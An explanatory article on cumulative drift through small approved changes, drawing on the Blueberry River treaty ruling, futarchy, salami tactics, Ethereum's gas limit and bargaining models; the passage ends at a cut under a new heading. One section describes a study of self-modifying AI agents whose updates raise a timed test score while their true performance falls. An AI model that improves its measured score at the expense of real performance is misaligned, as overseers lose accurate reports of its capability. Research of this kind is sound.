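# Cumulative drift from small approved policy changes

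## What drift through small approved changes means

Cumulative drift happens when many small approved changes move a policy, a body of rules or a stretch of land to a state that the people approving them would have rejected as a single proposal. It can happen wherever an institution judges proposals one at a time, even if the size of each proposal is limited. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have each described parts of the problem. AI safety researchers also encountered it when they tried to stop artificial agents from changing their surroundings too much.

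### The Blueberry River case

The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, which protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish but lets the government "take up" land for settlement, mining, lumbering and other purposes. For decades the province took up land one authorisation at a time. Between 2012 and 2016 alone, according to Blueberry River First Nations' *Treaty Case & Implementation Agreement*, the province approved more than 2,600 oil and gas wells, 1,884 kilometres of roads and 1,500 kilometres of new seismic lines, the strips that survey crews clear through forest.

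Blueberry River sued in 2015, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled in its favour in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021). Justice Emily Burke held that the province had breached the treaty by permitting development on this scale without an adequate way of assessing its cumulative effects. She also held that the province had taken up so much land that too little suitable land remained for Blueberry River's members to meaningfully exercise their rights. She based the infringement on the combined effects of development; the plaintiffs had not challenged any single permit or regulation, and she struck none down. According to Hamilton and Ettinger's *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (2021), no court had previously held that the cumulative effects of multiple projects could infringe a treaty.

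The parties disputed how much the land had changed. Justice Burke accepted that by September 2018, 85% of the roughly four-million-hectare claim area lay within 250 metres of a disturbance such as a road, a well or a logged block, and 91% lay within 500 metres. These figures measure nearness to a disturbance, not the area cleared or built on. A road ten metres wide and a kilometre long clears one hectare but puts at least fifty more within 250 metres. An earlier atlas, with data up to January 2016, gave 73% and 84%, but it left out trails, recreation sites and communities, so the later, wider definition may explain part of the apparent rise. The province objected that people can still hunt in a clearcut and that some disturbances do wildlife no harm. Justice Burke answered that either set of figures was significant, and relied on them along with members' testimony and evidence that moose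 and caribou had declined.

Much of the judgment concerns how officials missed the total effect of the permits. The Oil and Gas Commission approved hundreds of permits a year and had never refused one because of cumulative impacts on Blueberry River's treaty rights. It had no written guidance on how much disturbance was too much. Its main tool for tracking totals set trigger levels, but crossing one led only to further reporting. The energy ministry, which granted the underlying oil and gas rights, left cumulative effects largely to the Commission. The Commission took each grant to mean that the government considered the area open to development. An officer who wanted to reject a permit because of cumulative effects had to send the decision to a higher authority.

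The province did not appeal, and in January 2023 it signed an agreement with Blueberry River that limits new disturbance from oil and gas. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement*, the limit was expected to cut this disturbance by about half from the rate before the ruling. EMLI's *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop*, a set of slides from the provincial energy ministry, gives the limit as 750 hectares a year, with 200 for each of two named areas and 350 for the rest. The limit does not cover other industries or new wells on existing pads. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) made the limit binding by forbidding the energy regulator to authorise more, unless Blueberry River waives the requirement.

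That limit covers all permits together, which the old system never did. But it resets every January, so it slows total disturbance without capping it. The parties meant it to apply while they drew up land-use plans. Blueberry River sued on 8 July 2024 over the first of those plans, which covers an area called the Gundy (Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues, 2024, *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan*). Blueberry River First Nations (2025) said in a news release that it sued because the plan removed the disturbance limits from the whole of the Gundy. It also announced that its council had exempted six Petronas permits there from the limit and had declined to exempt two more. Blueberry River had opposed only 14 of the 1,238 applications decided in its claim area over the previous two years, and the regulator approved 13 of those 14.

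Undoing the accumulated change is slow. Bradley, Jones and Noble report that in 2026 the province had agreements to give seven Treaty 8 nations $283 million over ten years for restoration. An official testified at the trial that, under the province's definition, a road or seismic line counts as restored only after 35 years on upland and at least a century on lowland.

### The basic terms

A *step* is one approved change to a policy, a rule or a system. In northeastern British Columbia, each permit was a step. The *gate* is the test a proposal must pass to be adopted, such as a regulator's review, a vote or a market price. A *step cap* is a limit on the size or effect of any single step. The Commission used something close to a step cap in protected wildlife and old-growth areas, where it allowed development as long as no single permit had a "material adverse effect".

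A *baseline* is the state with which a reviewer compares a change. A *fixed baseline* stays the same as changes accumulate, while a *rolling baseline* moves to the new state after each one. Someone who asks what one more well adds to a valley that already has forty is using a rolling baseline, and the answer will usually be "not much". Justice Burke used a fixed baseline, the promise the Crown made when the treaty was signed. She saw the treaty as the start of a relationship in which some change was to be expected, and she asked whether enough of the promised way of life remained.

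*Displacement* is the distance between where a series of steps began and where it ended. *Drift* is displacement that built up through approved steps but would not have passed the same gate if proposed all at once.

The definition depends on whether the whole change would have been approved if someone had proposed it at once, which can be hard to establish. Nobody applied for permission to bring 85% of the Blueberry River claim area within 250 metres of a disturbance, so nobody knows how the Commission would have answered. It had no limit on the total and might conceivably have agreed. The judgment supports the narrower conclusion that the treaty did not allow the cumulative disturbance, and that the officials who decided on permits had no working method for applying the treaty to anything larger than a single permit.

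### Futarchy and the appeal of a step cap

Market prices can also serve as a gate. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. For each proposal, traders buy and sell an asset whose eventual payout depends on measured welfare, in two separate *decision markets*. Trades in the first market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. If the asset trades at 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, traders expect the policy to raise the measure by about three points. The policy becomes law if that gain exceeds the *adoption margin*, the minimum measured improvement that the rules require. Some DAOs, online organisations whose members typically govern them by voting with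 digital tokens, have taken an interest. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites Butter as a project that has built working versions, and warns that a handful of people may settle a market's design, and the values built into it, even where the members approve it in a routine vote.

A step cap looks especially attractive in such a system, because traders earn money by predicting the measure and have no reason to care about anything it omits. Suppose a welfare index counts income and health but not privacy. A proposal that gives up a great deal of privacy for a little income will score well and pass. Under a step cap, no single proposal can change more than a small part of the law or the budget, so the mistake does little harm, and voters can see that harm and amend the index before it gets worse.

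This argument is good for a single error but weaker for a series, because the index still has the same omission at the next decision, and traders have the same reason to favour a proposal that exploits it. The cap on each step protects privacy over the long run only if somebody notices the loss and corrects the index between steps. If nobody does, the size and number of the steps determine how far policy can drift.

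### When small steps add up to welcome reform

Much cumulative change is not drift. A legislature may debate and approve the end point of a pension reform, then phase the reform in over fifteen years. Phasing it in doesn't affect whether people wanted it.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, defended small steps that nobody had approved as a package. His critics held that incremental policy-making was inherently conservative. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied that a fast sequence of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than an occasional large reform. He argued that small changes provoke less antagonism, so they get through where a drastic proposal would stall. Twenty years earlier, he had argued that they are also easier to correct, since policy-makers learn from each one before they try the next.

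A series of small changes can win approval when the same changes proposed together would have been rejected. Lindblom valued this feature, but it also makes drift possible. Legislatures reject large packages for bad reasons as well as good ones, including timidity and a single faction's veto, so the fact that the combined change would probably have been rejected does not by itself prove that it is harmful.

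The US ban on smoking on aircraft is an example. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted 198 to 193 to ban smoking on flights of two hours or less. The vote was so close that a ban on every flight would almost certainly have failed. Congress extended the ban to nearly all domestic flights from 1990 and to international flights from 2000. These changes meet the definition of drift when measured against what the House would have accepted in 1987, although very few passengers would now want to reverse them.

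It helps to ask whether the approving body would have accepted the whole change at the start, and whether it would accept it at the end. If it would refuse both times, the change is clearly drift. If it would accept both times, the series was ordinary reform done in stages. The full smoking ban would have been refused at the start but accepted at the end, so the reason for the change of mind matters. Passengers and crews tried smoke-free cabins and preferred them, which is the kind of learning Lindblom described. Acceptance counts for less when the steps themselves have removed the alternative. British Columbia argued at trial that younger members of Blueberry River had lost interest in hunting and trapping. The Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected the argument. It reasoned that if some young people had turned away, the likely cause was the state of the land and the wildlife, since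 they had watched their relatives search for animals and find none.

### Planned drift, unplanned drift and "policy drift"

Some drift is deliberate. A person who wants the whole change, but knows it would not pass the approval gate, can split it into pieces and submit them one by one. The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi called this practice salami tactics, and the economist Thomas Schelling later analysed why it works.

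Other drift happens without anyone intending it. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of the passenger railway that once served Ithaca, New York. Travellers drove, flew or took the bus whenever that suited them better, the railway lost money, and the trains stopped. Yet the train was the only service people could count on in bad weather, and residents who seldom rode it might well have paid something to keep it available. The railway had no way to charge them for that, because it sold only tickets for particular trips, and its survival depended on those sales. Each traveller made a sensible choice for each journey, but nobody asked residents whether they wanted to lose the railway.

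Kahn was writing about consumers, whose purchases need no official approval, but his reasoning also applies to a regulator who decides one application at a time. The Blueberry River case mostly fits his account. Two agencies each relied on the other to watch the total, and the judge identified no plan to bring the territory to its condition in 2018. The outcome was not entirely accidental, though, because the judge found that the province had actively encouraged development there through its royalty programmes. Whether the cumulative change was planned affects which remedy will work. A rule that makes applicants submit related proposals together can hinder someone who is splitting up a plan, but it does little where hundreds of unconnected applicants each want one well.

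Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for a different process, in which a policy's effects change while its formal structure stays largely the same. Jacob Hacker used it this way in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), describing how circumstances change and legislators fail to update the rules, sometimes on purpose. For example, Congress raised the US federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 without tying it to prices, then left it unchanged for more than a decade while inflation reduced what it would buy. A step cap would not have prevented this, because there were no approved changes for it to limit. The usual remedy for policy drift is to change the rule more often, but in an institution prone to cumulative drift, this adds more steps through which that drift can build up.

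## How far a series of capped steps can travel

If each step is capped at size e, an institution that adopts n steps ends up at most n × e from where it began. Twenty reforms that each move at most 1% of a budget can together move at most 20% of it. But the cap does not limit n, so the possible total grows with each proposal the institution approves.

### Displacement and path length

*Path length* is the sum of the sizes of all the steps, including those that cancel out. If a council raises a speed limit from 50 to 60 kilometres an hour and later lowers it to 50 again, the path length is 20 and the displacement is zero. Displacement cannot exceed path length, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The two are equal only when every step is in the same direction, and displacement reaches its maximum, n × e, only when every step is also as large as the cap allows.

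Steps in random directions usually end much closer to the start than steps in the same direction. Suppose each of n steps has size e and an independent random direction. The squared displacement is then n × e² plus a cross term for each pair of steps. A cross term is positive when the two steps point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways, so the cross terms average to zero across many such series. The average squared displacement is therefore n × e², which makes the typical displacement about e × √n. A hundred random steps typically end about 10e from the start, compared with 100e for a hundred steps in the same direction.

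Even a slight lean in one direction eventually outweighs chance. Suppose each step has a 55% chance of moving policy one unit to the right and a 45% chance of moving it one unit to the left. Policy then moves right by an average of a tenth of a unit per step. After 100 steps, the lean has contributed about 10 units, roughly as much as chance, and an observer could easily miss it. After 10,000 steps, the lean has contributed about 1,000 units and chance only about 100. In northeastern British Columbia, almost all the steps went in one direction, because nearly every permit added disturbance and restoration takes decades.

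Many caps are percentages of the current value, so the steps compound. Thirty-five rises of 2% effectively double a quantity (1.02³⁵ ≈ 1.9999). If each rise were 2% of the original value, the total increase would be only 70%. With a rolling baseline, each rise is 2% of a larger value, so the thirty-fifth is almost twice as large as the first in absolute terms.

### Ethereum's block gas limit

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has worked under a compounding step cap for more than a decade. It records transactions in blocks and measures the computing work each transaction needs in units of "gas". The block gas limit is the most gas that a block's transactions may use in total. A higher limit lets the network handle more transactions, but the computers that run it must store more data and check each block faster. Whoever proposes a block chooses its gas limit. Miners did this until 2022, when validators,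 who put up a deposit of Ethereum's currency, took over.

Under the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.paris.fork*, part of the network's specification, a new block is rejected if its gas limit differs from the previous block's limit by 1/1,024 of that limit or more. The specification sets a minimum limit of 5,000 gas but no maximum. The rule compares each block only with the one immediately before it, so it uses a rolling baseline.

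Each block can therefore raise the limit by just under 0.1%. At that rate the limit doubles in about 710 blocks. Blocks come every 12 seconds, according to *Gas limit increase*, a technical note on testing higher limits, so doubling would take about two hours and 22 minutes. In a full day the limit could grow more than a thousandfold.

The gas limit has never come close to that pace for long. It was 5,000 gas at the network's launch in 2015, according to *Are we finally ready for a gas limit increase?*, and about 8 million at the end of 2017. The Block's *Ethereum miners are increasing the network's gas limit by 25%* (2020) reported that miners were moving it from 10 million to 12.5 million in June 2020. It reached 15 million in April 2021 and 30 million later that year, when a new fee system doubled the maximum size of a block. Then it barely moved until 2025. The Block's *Ethereum hits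 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* (2025) gives 36 million for February and 45 million for July, and The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* gives 60 million for 25 November. The 12,000-fold rise from 5,000 to 60 million took ten years, though at one block every 12 seconds the rule would have permitted it in under a day and a half.

Developers and operators have held Ethereum's gas limit in place by agreement. The limit depends on the proposers' own settings, the defaults in their software and the bids of firms that assemble blocks for them, according to a 2026 draft on Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the site where developers publish suggested changes. Developers test a higher value and recommend it, and operators usually follow. In 2025, enough operators soon adopted the recommended 45 million, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 5* (2025). The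 plan for 60 million, also on Ethereum Improvement Proposals, was to run test networks with every combination of the main software packages, fill the blocks with artificial transactions and fix any bugs before raising the limit in stages.

This process is much slower than the cap allows, as the next rise shows. At a meeting in Svalbard in spring 2026, developers settled on a target of 200 million, to follow an upgrade named Glamsterdam. The target relies on the upgrade giving computers more time to process each block and making it more expensive to add permanent data (Beiko, 2026, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*). In October the Ethereum Foundation postponed a trial of the upgrade on a test network called Hoodi, along with that network's own rise to 200 million. The new date is 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). In mid-November the limit on the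 main network was still 60 million (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories*). Under the step cap alone, validators could have raised it to 200 million in a little over four hours.

Validators who disagree partly cancel each other out, because each one moves the limit towards the value they prefer. Even a small majority can therefore control the limit without a formal vote. If 55% of proposers kept raising the limit and 45% kept lowering it, all as fast as they could, the limit would still double in about a day.

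Some developers have wanted a firmer ceiling. *EIP-3756* (lightclient, 2021) proposed making any block with a limit above 30 million invalid, arguing that proposers could otherwise choose any value and bypass the usual process for changing the network. The proposal stalled, and the limit is now twice that cap. A discussion of the more recent *EIP-8261* makes a similar complaint, that nothing in the protocol stops a popular software default or a few large operators from taking the network to an untested limit.

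Something like this happened on Ethereum Classic, a separate network that split from Ethereum in 2016 and kept the same 1/1,024 rule. McIntyre (2023), in *How Do Miners Change the Gas Limit in Ethereum Classic?*, recounts how its limit fell from the usual 8 million to 1 million in the autumn of 2023, even though every block complied with that rule. The disturbance began on 19 October. On 7 November a developer reported that he could not put new programs on the network, and about nine hours later another developer found the cause. They asked the mining pools to restore the old setting, the largest pool agreed within hours, and the limit was back at 8 million the next day. Nobody established which miners had lowered it or why. They may have set it wrongly by mistake, or they may have been trying to earn higher fees by making space scarce.

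Ethereum Classic recovered quickly because the same rule let the limit rise again at once. Ethereum used that flexibility too during an attack in September 2016, when the Ethereum Foundation's *Transaction spam attack next steps* (2016) asked users and miners to vote to cut the limit to about a third so that blocks could be processed faster. A much tighter cap on each step would have slowed this defence along with any harmful drift. lightclient's proposal would therefore have restricted only how high the limit could go, leaving proposers free to lower it.

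### A cap slows an optimiser without redirecting it

An optimiser is any process that keeps choosing changes because they raise a particular measure. Examples include a decision market and a company that adjusts its product to increase clicks. If the measure leaves something out, the optimiser may go too far in a direction that was good at first.

Let x be the measured result and x − x²/2 the true value. For instance, x might be the income a country gains by letting firms sell personal data, and x²/2 the loss of privacy, which is small at first but grows faster than the income. If each step is capped at 0.1, an optimiser that maximises only x takes a step of 0.1 every time.

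| Steps taken | Measure (x) | True value (x − x²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The first ten steps raise the true value to its maximum of 0.5, and the next ten undo the whole gain. The measure rises by 0.1 at every step, so it doesn't show when the true value starts to fall. Halving the cap to 0.05 doubles the number of steps but leaves the route unchanged.

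The extra time is useful if someone uses it to check the true value, but the turning point is hard to spot. The first step adds 0.095 to the true value, the tenth adds 0.005 and the eleventh subtracts 0.005. A reviewer would need a precise estimate of the true value to notice that the eleventh step did harm. By the time the losses are as large as the early gains, the true value is back at its starting level, even though the policy has changed a great deal.

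In this example the early steps are worth taking, but in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series in which every step does harm. They study AI agents that propose changes to their own code. An automatic gate accepts a change only if it raises a test score. The test has a time limit, as most real tests do. An agent's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its tested score is the number it solves within the limit.

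Their Proposition 2 uses 2k tasks, where k is any positive whole number. With k = 5 there are ten tasks. The first version of the agent solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count in the test, so its true score is ten and its tested score is zero. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, for a true score of nine and a tested score of one. With each further update, the agent solves one more of the slow tasks quickly and stops solving another. After five updates it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are five. In general, over k updates, the tested score rises from zero to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

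The gate measures the score correctly, and no part of the agent tries to deceive it. A cap on the percentage of tasks each update may affect would not help much. Each update changes the agent's behaviour on two tasks, which is a fifth of them when there are ten but only 0.2% when there are a thousand. With enough tasks, every update in the series stays within the cap, however small a percentage it allows.

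Moser and colleagues constructed these programs to prove that such a series can exist, so the proposition doesn't show how often real agents follow one. They suggest keeping the short test for routine updates and occasionally running a longer one, which would reveal the loss by counting the slow solutions. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted its proposals to the timing of the longer tests.

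### When a cap and an adoption margin bound the path

An institution can limit the number of steps by accepting only proposals that raise a measure by at least the adoption margin m. Suppose the measure can vary over a range R, such as 100 points. After n steps it has risen by at least n × m. It cannot rise by more than R, so n is at most R/m. Each step covers a distance of at most e, so the path length, and therefore the displacement, is at most e × R/m.

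Both rules are necessary. Without a margin, the steps could continue forever, each raising the measure by less than the one before. With a margin but no cap, the number of steps would be limited, but a single step could cross the whole range of possible policies.

The resulting limit may still be far too loose to restrict where policy ends up. Suppose R = 100 points, m = 0.5 points, and e is 2% of the width of the policy space, meaning the distance between the two most different policies available. At most 200 steps can pass, and together they can cover 200 × 0.02 = 4 times that width. No displacement can be larger than the width itself, so the limit rules out endless movement but doesn't rule out any displacement.

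To keep policy within a quarter of the space, the institution would have to raise the margin to 8 points or cut the cap to 0.125% of the space. The higher margin would block almost every modest improvement, and the lower cap might force even a routine reform to be split up. The bound is somewhat tighter if the measure starts high, because it has less room to rise. From a starting score of 60, at most 80 steps can pass, which still allows a path 1.6 times the width of the space.

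The bound also doesn't guarantee that the permitted path is a good one. In the privacy example, a measure with a range of 2 and a margin of 0.1 allows 20 steps, which is just enough for the last ten to undo everything the first ten gained.

### How the bound fails

The calculation assumes that gains on the measure add up from one step to the next, which is no longer true once the institution revises the measure. A policy that scored 95 under the old index may score 20 under the new one, which makes room for 150 more steps of half a point. Each revision can free up as much as the full range R, so ten revisions can make the total limit eleven times as large. But an institution that never revised its measure, in order to preserve the limit, would lose its main protection against the error in the privacy example.

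Outside events can have the same effect without any revision. If a recession lowers welfare by 30 points, a proposal can still pass in a decision market by raising welfare half a point above what it would otherwise be. The fall therefore creates room for another 60 half-point steps.

Noise is a more persistent problem, because every real gate estimates its measure with some error. Suppose the estimated effect of each proposal is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. About 31% of proposals that do nothing will then seem to gain at least half a point, and so pass. After roughly 650 such proposals, about 200 will have passed, the most the bound was supposed to allow in total, and the measure will not have moved. About 16% of proposals that lower the measure by half a point will also pass.

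Raising the margin to two points reduces the share of worthless proposals that pass to about 2%, but the gate then also rejects about 84% of proposals that would truly gain one point. Under these assumptions, no finite margin reduces the pass rate for worthless proposals to zero, so the number of adopted steps can grow without limit as more proposals are made.

Majority votes can go in a circle even when everyone's preferences are fixed and known. Suppose three councillors must choose whether to spend a grant on parks, roads or schools. Ann ranks parks first, then roads, then schools. Ben ranks roads first, then schools, then parks. Cara ranks schools first, then parks, then roads. If the current plan is parks, Ben and Cara will vote to replace it with schools. Ann and Ben will then vote to replace schools with roads, and Ann and Cara will vote to replace roads with parks. After three proper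 majority votes the council is back at parks, and the cycle can repeat. No single score for the plans can rise at every vote, because parks would have to end the cycle with a higher score than it started with.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles can extend much further than this. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) summarises his result as showing that, under fairly weak conditions, some finite series of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. The result assumes that voters are short-sighted and back whichever of the two options in each vote they prefer. Whoever chooses the order of the proposals can then choose the outcome.

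McKelvey's theorem allows successive proposals to be any distance apart, so it does not settle what happens when each step is capped. A simple example shows that small steps can still add up to a large change. Three districts vote on a series of budget changes. Each change gives two districts $1 million and costs the third $3 million, so it passes by two votes to one. If the districts take turns losing, after three votes each has gained $2 million and lost $3 million, leaving it $1 million worse off. After 300 votes, each is $100 million worse off, although no single change cost any district more than $3 million. All three would have voted against the total, so this is drift in the full sense of the term. A tighter cap would only increase the number of votes it takes.

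The districts could avoid this shared loss if they looked ahead. Bernheim and colleagues model a group whose members take turns proposing policy changes of any size and vote with the final outcome in mind. Such a group never ends up with a policy that every member would exchange for another available one. But in the kinds of policy dispute the researchers study, once enough members have had a chance to make proposals, the last proposer effectively dictates the final policy, which can leave every other member worse off than if the group had done nothing.

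## Splitting a large change into small ones: salami tactics

In salami tactics, the steps add up just as unplanned ones do, but someone chooses their size, order and timing with the opponents' likely response in mind.

### Where the term comes from

In Hungary's election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority and the Communists won 17% of the vote. By June 1948 the Communists had broken up the Smallholders, absorbed the Social Democrats and taken control of the state. In *How we took over Hungary*, a speech to party members, their leader Mátyás Rákosi (1952) said the Communists had started with modest claims wherever possible, so that their opponents would not join forces. They asked for state control of the banks before they asked to nationalise the largest ones. They nationalised industry in four or five stages over several years, demanding the mines first and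 the big machine factories and foundries later.

Rákosi used the phrase "salami tactics" more narrowly, for the way the Communists kept accusing particular Smallholder politicians of being reactionaries and pressing their party to expel them. The Smallholders expelled 21 deputies in March 1946 and went on losing members until the party fell apart. When TIME reported the speech in April 1952, it applied the phrase to the growing demands as well, and this broader sense has lasted.

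Rákosi may not have coined the phrase "salami tactics". Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary entry with a magazine report from June 1947 that people in Budapest were already joking that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. In the Hungarian text of his speech, Rákosi wrote only that "they" called it salami tactics at the time. The historian Norman Stone suggested that the phrase may have been invented by Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist politician whose party the Communists dissolved in 1947.

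It is also unclear how far the Communists followed a plan. According to *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, a web page with an extract from Mark Mazower's *Dark Continent* (1998), Mazower thinks commentators imposed the pattern afterwards on muddled and opportunistic events. The Communists also did not rely on small steps alone. Soviet troops occupied the country, and in February 1947, when parliament refused to lift the immunity of Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, the Soviet authorities arrested him anyway. Rákosi said that his party had controlled the state security police from the first day and never considered sharing it. Hungary is therefore a poor test of whether small steps can defeat a majority without force.

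### Why a commitment to resist fails

Thomas Schelling adopted the term in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military threats. He joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight.

The parents in this story see every step, but keeping a commitment to resist would require a serious response, which no single step justifies. The child can also test them with little risk by claiming that a step was an accident and withdrawing if they object.

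Suppose a defender loses 10 units by resisting, which stops all further slices but doesn't recover anything already lost. The defender loses 1 unit with each slice, and the intruder wants twenty. Considered alone, each slice is a smaller loss than resisting would be, so the defender accepts it. After twenty slices the defender has lost 20 units, twice the loss from one fight. The defender would have fought if the intruder had demanded everything at once. This is drift, and the gate is the defender's decision to fight or give way.

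A defender who counted the losses still to come would resist the first slice, because losing all 20 slices is worse than a fight, which does as much harm as losing 10. Resistance becomes less worthwhile with each slice the defender gives up. When the eleventh slice arrives, only ten remain, so a fight would do as much harm as it prevents. From the twelfth onwards, even a defender with perfect foresight should give way, because a fight would do more harm than losing the remaining slices.

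The defender also can't be sure that twenty slices are coming. Let q be the probability that the first slice begins the whole series, and suppose that otherwise nothing follows. A defender who gives way then loses 1 + 19q on average, which exceeds 10 only if q is above about 47%. An intruder who keeps the defender's estimate of q below that level gets the first slice without a fight. Schelling advised defenders to gain a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If they sometimes react fiercely to a small intrusion, and nobody can predict when, every small intrusion is risky for the intruder.

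### Maass's model of rival states

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) presents a formal model of these choices. One state decides whether to carry out a *fait accompli*, a change made without its rival's consent, which the rival must then accept or try to undo. By acting, the state loses c and gains influence i, and it may expect further gains later. The rival can give way, losing i plus any further losses x that it expects to follow. Or it can retaliate, losing r but reversing the change with probability v. Retaliation saves the rival v(i + x) on average, so the rival gives way when r > v(i + x).

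In the example above, r is 10, i is 1 and x is 19. If retaliation is certain to work, it saves 20 and the rival should fight. If it works less than half the time, it saves less than 10 on average, so the rival should give way even though it foresees the whole series.

By the same condition, a rival will tolerate any slice smaller than r/v − x. If r is 10 and reversal is certain, a rival that expects no further losses will tolerate slices below 10, while one that expects further losses of 6 will tolerate only slices below 4. An aggressor that wants to avoid a fight therefore faces its own step cap, which tightens as the rival expects larger further losses.

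Maass uses this model to derive five conditions that favour salami tactics. The rival would lose a lot by retaliating, and retaliation is unlikely to reverse the change. The aggressor loses little by making the change. The rival has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains.

Maass finds all five in the US acquisition of Florida from Spain. President James Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts. In 1810 he annexed the district around Baton Rouge, a month after rebels seized its Spanish fort. A US agent then gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who seized a border town and an island in East Florida. Madison disowned the agent when Britain protested, but told Georgia's governor not to make the rebels return the land. US forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, and the government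 said he had exceeded his orders.

Spain was fighting revolts across Latin America and could not sustain another war. In 1819 it gave up Florida in return for a firm border further west, and the United States renounced its claim to Texas. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that border and was now president, told his envoy in Mexico to try to move the border.

Maass's modern case is Russia. In 2008 it detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, and its troops later moved border fences forward by night. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin at first called them local self-defence groups. This time the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, which the Russian prime minister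 said had cost more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks Putin probably expected some punishment. Under the model, a state may still go ahead if its rival is unlikely to reverse the change and the gain is worth more than the penalty. In February 2022 Russia abandoned small steps and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western governments responded with much heavier sanctions and large arms deliveries, but still did not send their own armies to fight.

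These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Maass chose them for their close fit and did not examine states that held back. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) provides broader evidence from land seizures by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, such as an unclear stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. This supports Schelling's view that intruders look for places where a commitment is vague. But Altman counted individual seizures, so the figure does not show how often one led to another.

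### Do repeated demands grow?

Maass's model covers a single decision and treats later slices as guesses, so it doesn't show whether an aggressor who gets away with one slice should try another. Economists have studied this question with models in which a proposer makes a demand each period, and the receiver either accepts it and stays or leaves for good. The proposer does not know the receiver's threshold, which is the largest demand the receiver finds worth putting up with.

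In 2016 the economist Jean Tirole proved that, in the basic model, the proposer makes the same demand in every period as in a single meeting. Demands don't grow, even though each acceptance shows that the receiver's threshold is at least as high as the demand, which seems to give the proposer a reason to ask for more.

A hypothetical landlord has 80 tenants and must charge them all the same rent. Each tenant leaves if the rent exceeds their threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 2 to 10, with ten tenants in each one-unit interval. A rent of 5 keeps 50 tenants and brings in 250 a month. A rent of 4 keeps 60 tenants and a rent of 6 keeps 40, and each brings in 240. The landlord charges 5, and 30 tenants leave.

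The landlord now knows that all 50 remaining tenants will pay at least 5. But raising the rent to 6 would gain 1 from each of 40 tenants and lose 5 from each of the other ten, for a net loss of 10. The loss would have been the same before the 30 other tenants left, because they would have refused either rent. The landlord therefore does not raise the rent any further after the first month.

This result depends on the receiver's threshold for accepting being stable. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, shows that slicing returns if the threshold varies a little from one period to the next and the proposer cannot predict the variation. For example, a tenant may have a bad month or hear of another flat.

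Suppose only tenants with thresholds between 5 and 10 remain, and each month chance moves every threshold up or down by as much as 1, with all amounts equally likely. At a rent of 4, no tenant leaves, because even the one with the lowest threshold will pay it in the worst month. At a rent of 4.1, a tenant can leave only if they are among the 2% with a threshold between 5 and 5.1 and the month is among the worst 5%. Even then, their threshold falls below the rent only half the time, so the chance of losing any given tenant is about 1 in 2,000.

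Doubling the rise to 0.2 doubles both the proportion of tenants at risk and the proportion of months bad enough to drive them out, so the chance of losing a tenant goes up fourfold, to 1 in 500. The landlord's gain is proportional to the rise, but the risk is proportional to its square, so a small enough rise is always profitable. If a tenant is worth 400 in future rent, a rise of 0.1 gains 0.1 a month but loses 0.2 on average. A rise of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002.

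After each rise, the tenants with the lowest thresholds gradually leave in their bad months. The lowest remaining threshold increases, so a higher rent becomes safe and the landlord can repeat the calculation. Gieczewski proves that if the receiver thinks only about the current period, this continues until the receiver leaves. A cap on the size of each step would help little, because very small rises are the least risky for the proposer.

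A receiver who looks ahead can sometimes restrain the proposer, because a small extra demand may convince the receiver that much worse is coming and that it is better to leave now. This restraint weakens if the receiver cannot tell exactly how far the proposer has departed from what was expected. Gieczewski also finds that salami tactics are less of a problem when the receiver's circumstances are stable, or when the proposer can observe them.

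### Winning one vote at a time

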